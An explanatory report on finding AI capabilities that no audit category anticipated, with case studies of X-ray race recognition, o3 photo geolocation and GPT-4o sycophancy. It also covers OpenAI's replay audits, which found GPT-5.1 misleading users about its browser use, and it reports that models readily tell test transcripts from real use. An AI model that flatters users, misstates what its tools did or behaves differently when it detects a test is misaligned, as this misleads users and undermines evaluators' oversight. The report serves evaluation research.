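# Detecting AI capabilities that fit no predefined task category

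## What does it mean for a capability to fall outside a task taxonomy?

An AI capability audit is a structured attempt to find out what an AI model can do, usually before its developer releases it or while people are using it. Auditors generally choose a list of categories, such as hacking, biological weapons and persuasion, then write tests for each one and report how the model did. Most audited models are large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text and can answer questions, write software or, with the right tools, carry out long jobs on a computer.

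AI models acquire their skills through training rather than having them built in one at a time, so there is no complete list of skills to check against. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that even developers often find it difficult to predict which skills will emerge. A model may therefore have a capability that fits none of the categories in an auditor's taxonomy. Finding such a capability is a different problem from measuring those already listed.

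### The basic terms

A *capability* is something a model can do when suitably prompted, equipped or trained, whether or not it usually does it. A chatbot that normally answers in English has the capability to write Welsh if it produces good Welsh on request. One lucky success is not enough. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model can do X just when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". They also describe a model that is told to output 57 whatever the question and is then asked for 23 + 34. Its answer is correct, but this is no evidence that it can add.

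*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) formalizes the requirement that a capability be reliable. It counts a capability as present in a model $M$ if the average of a score $m$ over a range of questions $q$ and prompts $p$, $\mathbb{E}_{q,p}[m(M;q,p)]$, stays clearly above a baseline $\tau$ and survives small changes of wording. It calls a capability latent if prompting or steering brings it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. A safety auditor has reason to count some capabilities that need training as latent too, because an outsider who can train the model further could add them. There has to be some limit on how much training is allowed, though, or every model would count as having every capability.

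A *propensity* is what a model tends to do in a given situation, not what it can do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but favours one gender or age group, so it keeps producing a worse allocation than it is capable of. For a capability, the chance of success on a test item is $\sigma(a(\theta - b))$, where $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ the item's difficulty, $a$ a steepness and $\sigma$ an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so more ability never lowers it. For a propensity, the chance of success is highest at an intermediate level and falls on either side. For example, suppose a model must choose between \$10 for certain, a 50% chance of \$30 and a 1% chance of \$500. The middle option is worth most on average (\$15, against \$10 and \$5), and a model can miss it by being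 too cautious or too reckless.

A *task* is narrower than a capability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) treats a task as a particular specification of a problem, typically a mapping from inputs to outputs. For example, the input might be a film review and the output "positive" or "negative". Success at that task is some evidence that a system can judge the tone of writing, a capability that would show up in many other tasks too.

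*Elicitation* is the prompting, tools or further training that an auditor uses to bring out what a model can do. For example, an auditor might ask the model to work through a maths problem step by step, or give it a calculator. The UK's AI Security Institute says in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* that the purpose is to avoid underestimating the model. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability report that omits the elicitation describes only a test configuration.

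A *closed taxonomy* is a fixed list of categories, and every observation must be assigned to one of them. An example is a complaints form with a drop-down menu of six options that can't be submitted until one is chosen. An *open taxonomy* has a working procedure for recording observations that fit none of the categories and for adding new categories. Adding an "other" box to the complaints form makes it open only if someone acts on the entries. For example, a clerk might read them every week and create a seventh option once there are ten similar complaints.

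### An ordinary audit, step by step

Suppose a model can read three or four unsigned paragraphs and usually identify who wrote them, even when the writer is fairly obscure. An auditor would want to know about this skill. According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a skill becomes a dangerous capability when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. A government hunting an anonymous critic currently faces such a constraint, because comparing writing styles by hand is slow and requires expertise.

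An auditor testing this model would begin by choosing categories, perhaps from the research literature, a company's own framework, or the handful of risks named in the EU's code of practice. In this example, the auditor chooses hacking, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion, and autonomous operation.

To test for an ability, the auditor needs what Harding and Sharadin call queries, which are occasions for the model to show the ability, and a success condition for each. For hacking, a query might be a deliberately vulnerable program, and success might mean retrieving a hidden string from it. A benchmark is a fixed set of queries with a way of adding up the results.

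The auditor then tries to elicit the model's capabilities. One company framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) does this in two rounds. The first is a preliminary evaluation. If it cannot rule out a hazardous capability, a deeper evaluation follows, with prompt engineering, further training and software tools. When the model fails, someone has to interpret the failure. METR (2024), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, separates "spurious" bottlenecks, which are easy to fix, from "real" ones, which have no obvious fix.

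Evaluators then score the model and finally compare the score with a threshold. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) gives a fictional example in which the developer must maintain a specified level of security if a model reaches 60% on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking exercises.

The audit missed the ability to identify writers at the first step, when the auditor chose four categories and none of them concerned authorship. Each later step depends on the one before it. Without a category for authorship, nobody writes a query containing an unsigned text, and elicitation can't help because it improves a model's performance on the tests it is given. The final report therefore doesn't list the ability, even as untested.

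An ability outside the taxonomy can still appear in a transcript when a model does something unexpected during a test for something else. But a scoring program that checks only for the hidden string ignores the rest of the transcript, so evaluators can miss the ability again unless someone reads what the model wrote.

### Four ways to fall outside the list

An audit can miss a capability in at least four ways, each requiring a different fix, but people often don't say which one they mean.

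**No category exists.** In the case just described, the ability belongs under none of the auditor's four headings, so the auditor has to add a new one. This is the strict sense of *unlisted capability*.

**A category exists but has no adequate test.** The auditor might add a fifth heading, "privacy", whose description includes revealing who wrote an anonymous text, but test it only by asking for the home addresses of named people. The model declines or answers incorrectly, so the report records a low privacy risk. The ability to identify writers is an *untested capability*. In one respect this is worse than having no heading, because readers of the report will think someone tested for this ability.

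It is also common for a capability to fall outside a taxonomy. Harding and Sharadin observe that most capabilities have no benchmark because benchmarks take effort to build, and that some capabilities resist benchmarking, including those that most humans lack and so understand poorly. Even a large collection of test material can cover some areas poorly. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) measured how well LMSYS Chatbot Arena, a benchmark built around chatbot conversations, covers the concepts that researchers can identify inside a small language model. Step-by-step mathematical explanation was among the best covered. Checking factual consistency and rejecting inappropriate requests were among the worst covered, though a safety auditor would expect any list of tasks to include both.

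**A tester may notice a capability but file it under the nearest category.** For example, a tester asks a model to summarize an unsigned newspaper column, and the model also correctly names the columnist. The logging form requires a category, and "Literary knowledge" looks closest. The tester therefore records the observation as another correct answer about literature, where someone concerned about anonymity is unlikely to look for it.

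Better forms help only up to a point. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) sorts research papers on language models by the capability they study and allows several labels per paper. Its annotation process used several models, arbitration between them and expert review, but some ambiguity between neighbouring domains remained. Sorting papers is presumably easier than sorting odd remarks in transcripts, since an annotator can find a paper's subject in its abstract. A second label also doesn't help if neither label describes what the model did. In that case the auditor has to reread the transcripts, which is possible only if they were kept along with the labels.

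**The ability is a new combination of listed ones.** Suppose the taxonomy includes style analysis, web search and document comparison, each with a decent test. A model identifies writers by describing the quirks of a passage, searching for people who share them, and comparing samples. The scores for these steps do not give a score for the whole, even though the taxonomy arguably covers the ability by listing every step. They therefore do not show whether the model is a curiosity or a serious tool for unmasking people. If it succeeds at each step 70% of the time, independently, it completes all three on about 34% of attempts. If it can also recognise a wrong result and start again, up to five attempts in all, it succeeds about 88% of the time.

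*Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) starts from the observation that most interesting tasks require several abilities together. An auditor cannot simply list every combination, since twenty abilities already yield 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. The auditor can test some whole jobs from beginning to end, but then has the new problem of choosing which jobs to test.

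### Unknown unknowns

A *known unknown* is a question that the auditor has asked but not answered. For example, an auditor may wonder whether a model can identify writers but have no test for it. A risk that an auditor deliberately leaves to others is also a known unknown. METR's evaluation protocol (2024), for instance, targets risks from autonomous systems, mentions other types of risk that it would not catch, and recommends separate evaluations for those. An *unknown unknown* is a question that has not occurred to the auditor. What counts as one depends on what the auditor knows, so the same ability can be an unknown unknown to security engineers and an obvious thing to check for a linguist who studies disputed authorship.

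A capability that falls outside a taxonomy is different from an emergent capability, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as one that arises unexpectedly in training and is hard to predict. A model might abruptly become good at arithmetic even though the taxonomy has long had a heading and a test for it. Anyone who considered the question might have predicted that a model trained on millions of signed articles would learn to recognise their authors, even if the taxonomy had no heading for that skill.

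Unknown risks can also fall within a known category. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* separates classifying known risks from searching for unknown ones, and its example of an unknown risk involves biological weapons, a category on almost every list. Auditors had assumed that a model would help an attacker through knowledge it absorbed in training. Once models could take in very long documents, a user could supply that knowledge directly, but the existing tests covered only knowledge from training.

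*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the general problem using two sets. $\mathcal{K}_{relevant}$ contains the behaviours and capabilities that matter in the situations under assessment, and $\mathcal{K}_{assessed}$ contains those that evaluation has adequately characterised. An audit misses whatever is in the first set but not the second. The paper cautions that these limits create uncertainty but do not prove that a dangerous hidden capability exists. Nobody can list $\mathcal{K}_{relevant}$ in full, so the size of the difference between the sets is also unknown.

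### How fine should the list be?

Whether a capability falls outside a taxonomy depends on how finely the taxonomy divides tasks. A category as broad as "reasoning" includes every capability, from identifying a writer to planning a burglary or solving a crossword. An auditor who used only that category could truthfully claim complete coverage.

A capability can fit within a broad category and still be hard to detect. Imagine a reasoning test of 1,000 questions, ten of them about authorship. A model that goes from getting all ten wrong to getting all ten right gains one percentage point overall, which looks like noise. Real schemes are less extreme but have a similar problem. *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (2025) describes a scheme that borrows six levels from educational theory: remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate and create. Identifying a writer presumably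 counts as analysis, along with reading a balance sheet.

At the other extreme, a taxonomy might have categories as narrow as identifying British newspaper columnists from fewer than 300 words of their writing. Identifying American bloggers would then fall outside the taxonomy, as would almost everything else a model does, and most categories would contain too few test items to support any conclusion. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) takes a middle course by grouping test items with similar conditions into "capability slices". It counts a pattern as a capability only if it is consistent across one or more slices, because a single failed item might reflect ambiguous wording or an error in reading the answer.

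A reasonable working rule is that a category is narrow enough if a model's score on its tests predicts fairly well how the model will do on other tasks in the category. "Reasoning" is much too broad by that standard. The rule also means that a count of capabilities outside a taxonomy is meaningless until someone specifies the taxonomy and how narrow its categories are.

### Embeddings and clusters

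People looking for capabilities that a taxonomy leaves out often use two techniques. The first is the *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents a text or other item, so that similar items lie close together. A neural network produces the numbers, commonly several hundred or more for each text. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. With only two numbers per text, for example, (4, 1) and (3, 1) have a cosine of about 0.997, while (4, 1) and (−1, 4) have a cosine of 0. An auditor can use embeddings to find every transcript that resembles a surprising one without having to name what they share. But what counts as similar depends on how the network learned. If its embeddings mainly reflect subject matter, a request to identify the author of a gardening column may be placed close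 to requests about gardening.

*Clustering* means grouping items by similarity without labels fixed in advance, and it usually starts from embeddings. In the best-known method, k-means, the analyst chooses a number of groups, k, and the program places k centre points among the items. It assigns each item to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. The choice of k sets the grain. With k at 5, the groups may be as broad as "reasoning", and with k at 5,000 they may be too small to interpret. K-means also forces every item into a group, much like the drop-down menu. Other methods look for dense regions and leave isolated items unassigned, so an ability seen only two or three times may get no group. Neither kind of method names the groups. A person or another model has to read the items in each group and name it, and may still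 choose the nearest familiar word.

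## How have unanticipated abilities been noticed so far?

People noticed most of the well-documented surprises without using embeddings or clusters. Radiology researchers noticed one while trying to explain why diagnostic models made more mistakes with some racial groups. Users of a new chatbot noticed another while getting it to guess where they had taken their photos. In another case, some OpenAI testers felt that a model was slightly off, and the company released it anyway.

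The OpenAI testers and a later OpenAI team that replayed old conversations each found a propensity rather than an unanticipated ability. Nobody doubted that the models could behave as they did. Both cases are still useful here because OpenAI has published unusually detailed accounts of how people noticed the behaviour, or could have noticed it sooner.

### Recognising race in X-rays

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) describes a widespread but unspoken belief among radiologists that it is almost impossible to tell a patient's race from a medical image. Yet in an earlier study, models given only chest X-rays wrongly classed Black and female patients as healthy more often than white and male patients. One possible explanation was that the models could recognise race from the image itself.

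To test this, the researchers trained standard image-recognition networks to predict patients' self-reported race. They used three collections of chest X-rays, each covering more than 50,000 patients, and limited the groups to Asian, Black and white. They tested each network on patients who were not in its training data, first from the same collection and then from the other two.

The measure was the AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen Black patient a higher score for "Black" than a randomly chosen patient from another group. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect network gets 1. The chest X-ray networks scored 0.97 to 0.99 within their own collection and 0.91 to 0.98 on the others. Networks distinguishing Black from white patients scored 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

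The team then looked for an ordinary explanation. Perhaps the networks were picking up body weight, or diseases that are more common in one group. In that case a model given only this information should do about as well as one given the X-ray, and the networks should do badly once the information was gone. These are the results for recognising Black patients:

| What the model had to go on | AUC |
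|---|---|
| Body-mass index only | 0.52–0.55 |
| Disease labels only | 0.57–0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |
| X-rays of patients with no disease finding | 0.94 |
| X-rays without bone-density information | 0.94–0.96 |
| X-rays, after training on data with an equal distribution of disease | 0.75 |

Only the last row offers much support for an ordinary explanation. The drop to 0.75 suggests that some of the networks' success may have depended on disease, though 0.75 is still well above chance.

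The researchers also filtered out the broad shapes in the images until the radiologists on the team could not tell that a picture was an X-ray, and the networks still performed well. The networks usually did almost as well with one ninth of an image as with the whole. The team never found a region or feature that accounted for the result, and their case that the ability is real rests largely on this series of failed attempts to find another explanation.

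This is an unlisted capability in the strict sense, because people are unlikely to write a heading for a task they believe is impossible. Gichoya and colleagues noted that regulators had no strong process for identifying such abilities. There had been hints, since earlier models had predicted age and sex from chest X-rays and retinal photographs. The first version of the findings appeared in July 2021 in *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues), about two years after two of the three X-ray collections were released.

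Jabbour and colleagues had already tested for this ability in 2020 and reported an AUC of only 0.66 for race on 1,296 chest X-rays, with an uncertainty range from 0.54 to 0.79. An auditor who relied on that figure would have recorded the ability as weak. Gichoya and colleagues suspect that the earlier study's training method lowered its score.

The researchers trained these networks to predict race, so the experiment shows only that the images contain this information and that ordinary networks can learn to extract it. It doesn't show whether a network trained to find pneumonia would also learn to do so. Gichoya and colleagues suggest that diagnostic models appear to use the ability, but they infer this from the earlier studies of unequal errors and did not measure new ones.

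The result also doesn't carry over to every kind of medical data. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) examined heart ultrasound videos. Models predicted age and sex accurately, but were worse at race and did not transfer well between hospitals. The experiments suggested that they were inferring race from other characteristics that differ between the groups. But in *Bias in vital signs?* (2025), Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues found that models could learn patients' race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. An auditor who added a category for this ability would need a separate test for each type of data.

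### A sentence added to the prompt

The X-ray researchers had to train new networks. A language model can also have an ability that goes unnoticed simply because nobody has asked for it in the right way.

By 2022 researchers knew that language models were good at picking up a task from a few worked examples in the prompt. Kojima (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, left out the examples and added the sentence "Let's think step by step" before each answer. This significantly improved the models' scores on several sets of arithmetic problems. It also helped with symbolic puzzles, such as tracking a coin that people may or may not have flipped, and with logic problems about dates and shuffled objects. The sentence was the same for every task, and the models received no further training.

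The usual explanation is that a language model writes its answer one piece at a time and can use what it has already written. For example, suppose a shop has three boxes of 12 pencils and sells seven pencils, and the model is asked how many are left. If it must answer at once, it has to multiply and subtract before writing 29, but if it first writes "3 × 12 = 36", it only has to subtract 7.

The discovery came from outside OpenAI, the company whose models were most widely available. Outside developers had been using its GPT-3 family since 2020, so people had been testing models of this kind for about two years before the paper appeared in May 2022. Several benchmarks already covered arithmetic, and the models did poorly on them without worked examples. These tests were inadequate because of the way the questions were usually asked.

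Kojima concluded that researchers should explore what a model can already do before they build training data or examples to teach it.

Asking models for steps has since become less necessary because developers now train models to reason at length before answering. People noticed the next unanticipated ability in one of these models, OpenAI's o3.

### Working out where a photo was taken

The example of an auditor missing a model's ability to identify anonymous writers was invented. The closest well-documented case is the ability to work out where a photograph was taken. People who post a picture without giving its location may be relying on strangers not being able to find it, and a tool that can is useful to a stalker.

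OpenAI (2025) released o3 on 16 April 2025. The model could search the web, and could crop and transform images while it reasoned. BGR's *ChatGPT can now guess where a photo was taken* (2025), published the next day, reported that users were already finding that o3 could often deduce a location from the image alone. The journalist Kelsey Piper then made the ability famous by giving o3 a photo of a fairly nondescript beach, which it correctly identified as Marina State Beach in Monterey, California.

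Many people suspected that o3 was not guessing locations from the image alone, since a photo file can contain hidden data about where the camera was, and a chatbot may know something about its user. The second concern was justified. In *Watching o3 guess a photo's location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining*, Willison (2025) had to switch off ChatGPT's memory to stop the model using earlier conversations.

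In Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*, Scott Alexander tested how well o3 could tell where a photo was taken. The title refers to a game in which players guess the location of a street photograph. As precautions, Alexander used screenshots of the pictures to remove their metadata, flipped them left to right, and mostly chose old personal photos that were not online. o3 correctly identified a spot near Gorak Shep in Nepal from a picture of rocks and a flag. It also placed a featureless plain in the right region, on the border of Texas and New Mexico, though its exact guess was about 110 miles off. But it guessed Ohio for a dormitory in California, Minnesota for a house in Michigan, and the Ganges for a close-up of the Mekong River.

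o3 was very good, but not magical. Alexander reports that it only narrowly beat an expert player, Sam Patterson, and that a few other people outscored it on the same pictures. He thought those pictures were too easy to settle the matter, since about half had visible place names.

Piper built up a very long prompt by asking o3, after each mistake, how it could have avoided the error. Nobody seems to have measured the prompt's effect at the time. A year later, Goedecke's *The famous o3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work* (2026) compared the prompt with a one-line request, using 200 photos collected from public websites. The test took about six hours and cost \$15.

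| Model and prompt | Median error | Within 25 km | Within 100 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, one-line prompt | 83 km | 58 of 200 | 109 of 200 |
| o3, Piper's prompt | 102 km | 59 of 200 | 99 of 200 |
| GPT-5.4, one-line prompt | 163 km | 26 of 200 | 74 of 200 |
| GPT-5.5, one-line prompt | 157 km | 39 of 200 | 77 of 200 |

The difference between the two prompts' results is small enough to be noise, and even if it is real, the long prompt didn't help. The ability was easy to bring out, and people credited an elaborate prompt because they saw good answers after using it. With the step-by-step prompt, one short sentence did make a large difference. It is hard to tell these cases apart without running the same questions with both prompts.

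The photos were public, so some may have been in the models' training data. Goedecke argues that the models would have done better if they had memorised the locations, and that comparing the models is informative either way.

The BGR report shows that some users noticed the ability within a day of o3's release, so Goedecke is wrong that it went unnoticed for two weeks. It took longer for the news to spread and for anyone to check it carefully.

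OpenAI had considered this category well before that. Its *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), the safety report on an earlier model that could read images, lists location tests under privacy. The report concluded that the model usually could not identify a location more precisely than the city, which made it less likely that someone could use it to find a person's exact location.

In one sense o3 did not overturn that conclusion. It came within 25 km on 29% of Goedecke's photos, so it usually did no better than the right city either. But people were surprised that it could get so close from a picture of sand or rocks. A test that measures only how precise the answer is, and not how little information the photo contains, would miss that change. The case is therefore an example of an existing category that lacks an adequate test. It may also involve a new combination of listed abilities, because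 inspecting details of an image and searching the web are both unremarkable on their own.

The last two rows of the table show that OpenAI's newer models had nearly twice o3's median error. An auditor therefore can't assume that an ability found in one model will remain in its successor, or that testing the latest model will show what older ones could do.

### A feeling that something was off

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Any capable chatbot can flatter if asked, so this case concerns a propensity rather than an ability.

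OpenAI had checked the update in several ways. Automated tests of the model's personality and of abilities such as maths and coding generally looked good. The safety tests that could stop a release focused mostly on harm by malicious users. In a trial with a small number of real users, people seemed to like the new version. Experienced staff also talked to the model in sessions the company informally calls "vibe checks".

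Some of these testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh these impressions against favourable measurements. It released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

Sycophancy was a known category of risk at OpenAI, but none of the evaluations the company ran before releases tracked it. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while. Researchers at the company were also studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but that work had not yet become part of the release process.

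The testers' remarks also show how people can put an observation in the closest familiar category. "Tone and style" sounds like a matter of taste, so a manager might understandably give more weight to good user ratings. A report that the model was encouraging people's bad decisions would have been harder to dismiss, even if it described the same conversations.

The failure of the trial with users is harder to explain, since they were talking to the sycophantic model itself. It probably failed because it measured approval. OpenAI judged the trial partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often give a thumbs-up to a model that agrees with them. The update had also added a training signal based on the same kind of rating, so the trial was poorly suited to revealing problems caused by training on that signal.

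Testing each change separately also didn't reveal the model's sycophancy. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have caused it in combination.

After the release, OpenAI took about two days of monitoring early use and user feedback to recognise the problem. On Sunday 27 April it changed the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It has since said it will add tests for sycophancy and block a release over bad behaviour even if the only evidence is testers' impressions. The second change matters more for unlisted problems, because a test for sycophancy will not catch other kinds of bad behaviour.

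### Replaying old conversations

A developer can test a new model before users meet it by giving it conversations that users have already had. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers take a random sample of ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use, remove identifying details, and cut each conversation off after a message from the user. The new model then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on the company's list. If it finds one, the researchers add a category and write instructions for a grading model to count it.

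The main discovery so far is a behaviour called "calculator hacking", which appeared with GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. For example, a user who asked for a figure might think the model had looked it up when it had only done a sum. This is also a propensity rather than a new ability, since models were already known to be able to type a sum into a browser.

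Calculator hacking had no category of its own, but it resembles "lying about tools", a category on OpenAI's current list that covers misstating what a tool returned. A hurried reviewer could easily have filed the new behaviour there, and OpenAI would then have seen a rise in a familiar problem without learning that it had a new cause.

The researchers found calculator hacking in the replayed conversations only in retrospect. They claim that the audit would have caught it before release, but call this limited evidence because it rests on one fairly common behaviour. The case is still a better demonstration than a hypothetical example, since the audit did not depend on an existing test for calculator hacking.

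An ordinary test suite might miss the behaviour because it is rare. In GPT-5.4, a later model, it occurred in about 35 of every 100,000 replies, so an auditor who wrote 500 prompts resembling normal use would have about a 16% chance of seeing it at least once. Test prompts also often don't resemble normal use, and a model that can spot a test may behave differently in it. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to tell real conversations from tests, it labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each type of traditional test as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations.

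The behaviour was hard to predict even when it had a category. For GPT-5.4, the replay method forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, about a twentieth of the true figure. The researchers attribute this mainly to differences between the replay set-up and the real product. Replaying old conversations also can't show what users will do with an entirely new feature, because the people in those conversations didn't have it.

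Another OpenAI method starts from users' reactions. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) had AI models search past conversations for places where the user's mood got worse, then judge whether ChatGPT had caused it. These conversations were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec. In one, ChatGPT wrote a spreadsheet program that deleted whole rows when the user may have wanted to clear only certain cells. The error became apparent only when the annoyed user returned to say that all the data had gone. Anthropic has a related system, Clio, which groups conversations by subject and can help its staff monitor a new launch.

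Looking for unhappy users is a sensible way to find failures, but it is poorly suited to the two surprises of April 2025. People generally enjoyed watching o3 locate their photos, and many users liked the sycophantic GPT-4o. When an ability pleases the user but harms someone else, or harms the user later, the conversation may show no annoyance.

### What gets noticed, and what doesn't

In four of these five cases, someone had a way to check the model's answers. The X-ray collections recorded each patient's race, the arithmetic problems came with solutions, and Piper knew which beach was in the photo. With calculator hacking, a grader could compare what the model told the user with its recorded reasoning. The testers of GPT-4o had only an impression, and OpenAI gave more weight to measurements of something else.

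That is a reason to expect audits to be worse at finding abilities whose results are hard to verify. Suppose a model were unusually good at judging which of a company's employees would be easiest to bribe. A user who asked out of curiosity would get a plausible name but couldn't check whether it was right, so thousands of people could see the ability at work without anyone recognising it.

Users are also more likely than testers to encounter a rare ability by chance, because they hold far more conversations. If an ability appears in one of every million conversations, a hundred testers who each hold 1,000 conversations have about a 10% chance of encountering it, while a hundred million conversations with the public would produce it about 100 times. This helps to explain why users spotted o3's skill within a day. Waiting for users to find dangerous abilities still isn't a good safety policy,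 because by the time they notice one, it is already available to everyone else.

These cases are a poor guide to how common unexpected abilities are or what they are usually like, because they include only the ones somebody noticed. Suppose models have 100 unexpected abilities. Fifty are easy to spot, and each has a 60% chance of being noticed. The other fifty are hard to spot, and each has a 2% chance. On average, people will notice 30 of the easy ones and one of the hard ones. Someone who generalized from those 31 would conclude that nearly all unexpected abilities are easy to spot, when half are hard to spot.

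The same problem affects the delays before discovery. Users noticed o3's skill within a day, while the step-by-step prompt took about two years to appear. The average of these figures, about a year, would understate how long surprises take to come to light, because it leaves out abilities that nobody has found yet, some of which may never be found. If nobody had shown o3 a photo before people moved on to newer and less accurate models, its skill might have gone unrecorded.

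Someone also has to publish the discovery. At least three of the five cases involve OpenAI's models, perhaps more because ChatGPT has so many users and OpenAI publishes detailed accounts of its mistakes than because of the models themselves. People who find a harmless trick are free to post it online, but a burglar who finds that a model can pick out empty houses from holiday photos has good reason to keep that secret.

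Goedecke asks which obscure capabilities of past models nobody ever found. We cannot answer that from known cases, but they do show that real audits and release checks have missed abilities and behaviours, including some that fit an existing category.

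## What can taxonomies built from records of human activity show, and what do they miss?

Companies that run chatbots hold records of millions of conversations. They can sort these records into categories to see what people use a model for, without waiting for a journalist to discover an unexpected use. An auditor could then look for categories that the list of tests doesn't cover.

The categories can come from an existing list or from the conversations themselves. In the top-down approach, an analyst takes a list, such as a government catalogue of jobs, and matches each conversation to an entry. In the bottom-up approach, a program groups similar conversations and then names the groups. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published detailed accounts of both.

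### Matching conversations to a catalogue of jobs

The US Department of Labor's O\*NET database lists the tasks people do in around 800 occupations, by Anthropic's count. One task for marketing managers, for example, is coordinating trade shows. In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) matched one million Claude conversations to these tasks. Their work became the first edition of the Anthropic Economic Index.

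O\*NET has nearly 20,000 task statements, too many for a model to compare with every conversation. The researchers therefore arranged them in a tree, with broad groups at the top and single tasks at the bottom. Claude starts at the top, chooses the branch that best fits the conversation, and repeats this until it reaches a task. If it chooses the wrong branch near the top, the mistake is hard to correct lower down.

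Handa and colleagues tried to exclude conversations with no relevance to any job. Claude assigned each of the others to the most relevant O\*NET task, even if the fit was poor. If a user asked where an old holiday photo was taken, the researchers might exclude the conversation because it isn't work, or Claude might assign it to a travel agent's task. Neither outcome creates a new category, so O\*NET works here as a closed taxonomy. The researchers acknowledge that it cannot capture new tasks that AI creates, and suggest that bottom-up methods could detect them.

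The matching does show how known kinds of work are distributed. In the first edition, computer and mathematical occupations accounted for 37.2% of conversations. In about 36% of occupations, people used Claude for at least a quarter of the listed tasks. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) puts that computer and mathematical share at roughly 30%, and management at 4% of sessions. The later figures cover more products, so part of the difference may come from the sample. NeuronFeed, summarizing the March 2026 edition, reports that the ten most common tasks fell from 24% of traffic on Claude.ai in November 2025 to 19% in February 2026. Less common tasks now make up more of the traffic, and surprises are presumably most likely among them.

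The June edition also sorts conversations by what Claude produced, using more than 30 types of output. The classifier found an output in 93% of conversations, but the most common type, "explanations", is broad. It accounts for 17% of conversations and would include both an explanation of a tax form and an explanation of who probably wrote an anonymous blog.

A taxonomy can also lack categories for large areas of work. Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* sorted 1.2 million sessions with Cowork, an agent for office work, into 20 categories. The biggest was business process and operations, with a third of all usage. The Decoder points out that the list has no separate categories for marketing, finance or human resources, and that Anthropic thinks this probably helps explain the size of the biggest category. If the work of whole departments can be counted under another category,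 an unfamiliar ability that appears in a few hundred sessions is unlikely to stand out.

### Growing categories from the conversations

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes Anthropic's bottom-up system, which the company now calls Anthropic Insights. The system starts with *facets*, which are attributes of a conversation. A program can compute some of them, such as the number of messages. For others, Claude reads the conversation and answers a question, such as what task the user wanted done. Claude answers with a short summary and is instructed to leave out private details.

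Clio then turns each summary into an embedding and groups the embeddings with k-means, which can produce many thousands of clusters. Claude reads a sample of the summaries in each cluster and writes a title and description. Finally, Clio arranges the clusters into a hierarchy of broader headings, so that an analyst can start from a few dozen headings and work down.

In one example that Tamkin and colleagues give from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, a player of the Roblox game Jailbreak asks why their crew would want to play ranced three-a-side matches when the top crews are online. Clio put this in a cluster about advice on competitive gaming. The next level up combined competitive gaming with the business side of sport, and the top level covered creating and analysing media and entertainment. Each grouping is reasonable, but someone who read only the top heading would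 not guess what the player had asked.

The researchers estimate that running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs \$48.81 at 2024 prices, or about a twentieth of a cent per conversation. Extracting the facets accounts for nearly all of that cost. An analyst can therefore afford to run Clio several times with different questions.

What a taxonomy shows depends heavily on the question asked about each conversation. The tester mentioned earlier asked a model to summarize an unsigned newspaper column and also got the columnist's name. If the facet is the task the user requested, the summary will probably say that the user wanted a column summarized, and the fact that the model named the columnist will be lost before clustering begins. An analyst could instead ask whether the model did anything surprising, but if Claude has to find something in every conversation, it will do so even when nothing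 is there. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) illustrates this problem with a question about users' attitudes to running. Claude might decide that someone who asks for book recommendations dislikes running, because reading is a stationary activity. Anthropic recommends including an explicit "nothing notable" option.

### What the accuracy tests measured

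In tests of Clio, staff compared 200 conversations with Claude's summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The errors were usually in summaries of long conversations on several topics, which sometimes left out some of the user's requests. Staff also checked 5,904 cluster assignments and found that on average about 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there.

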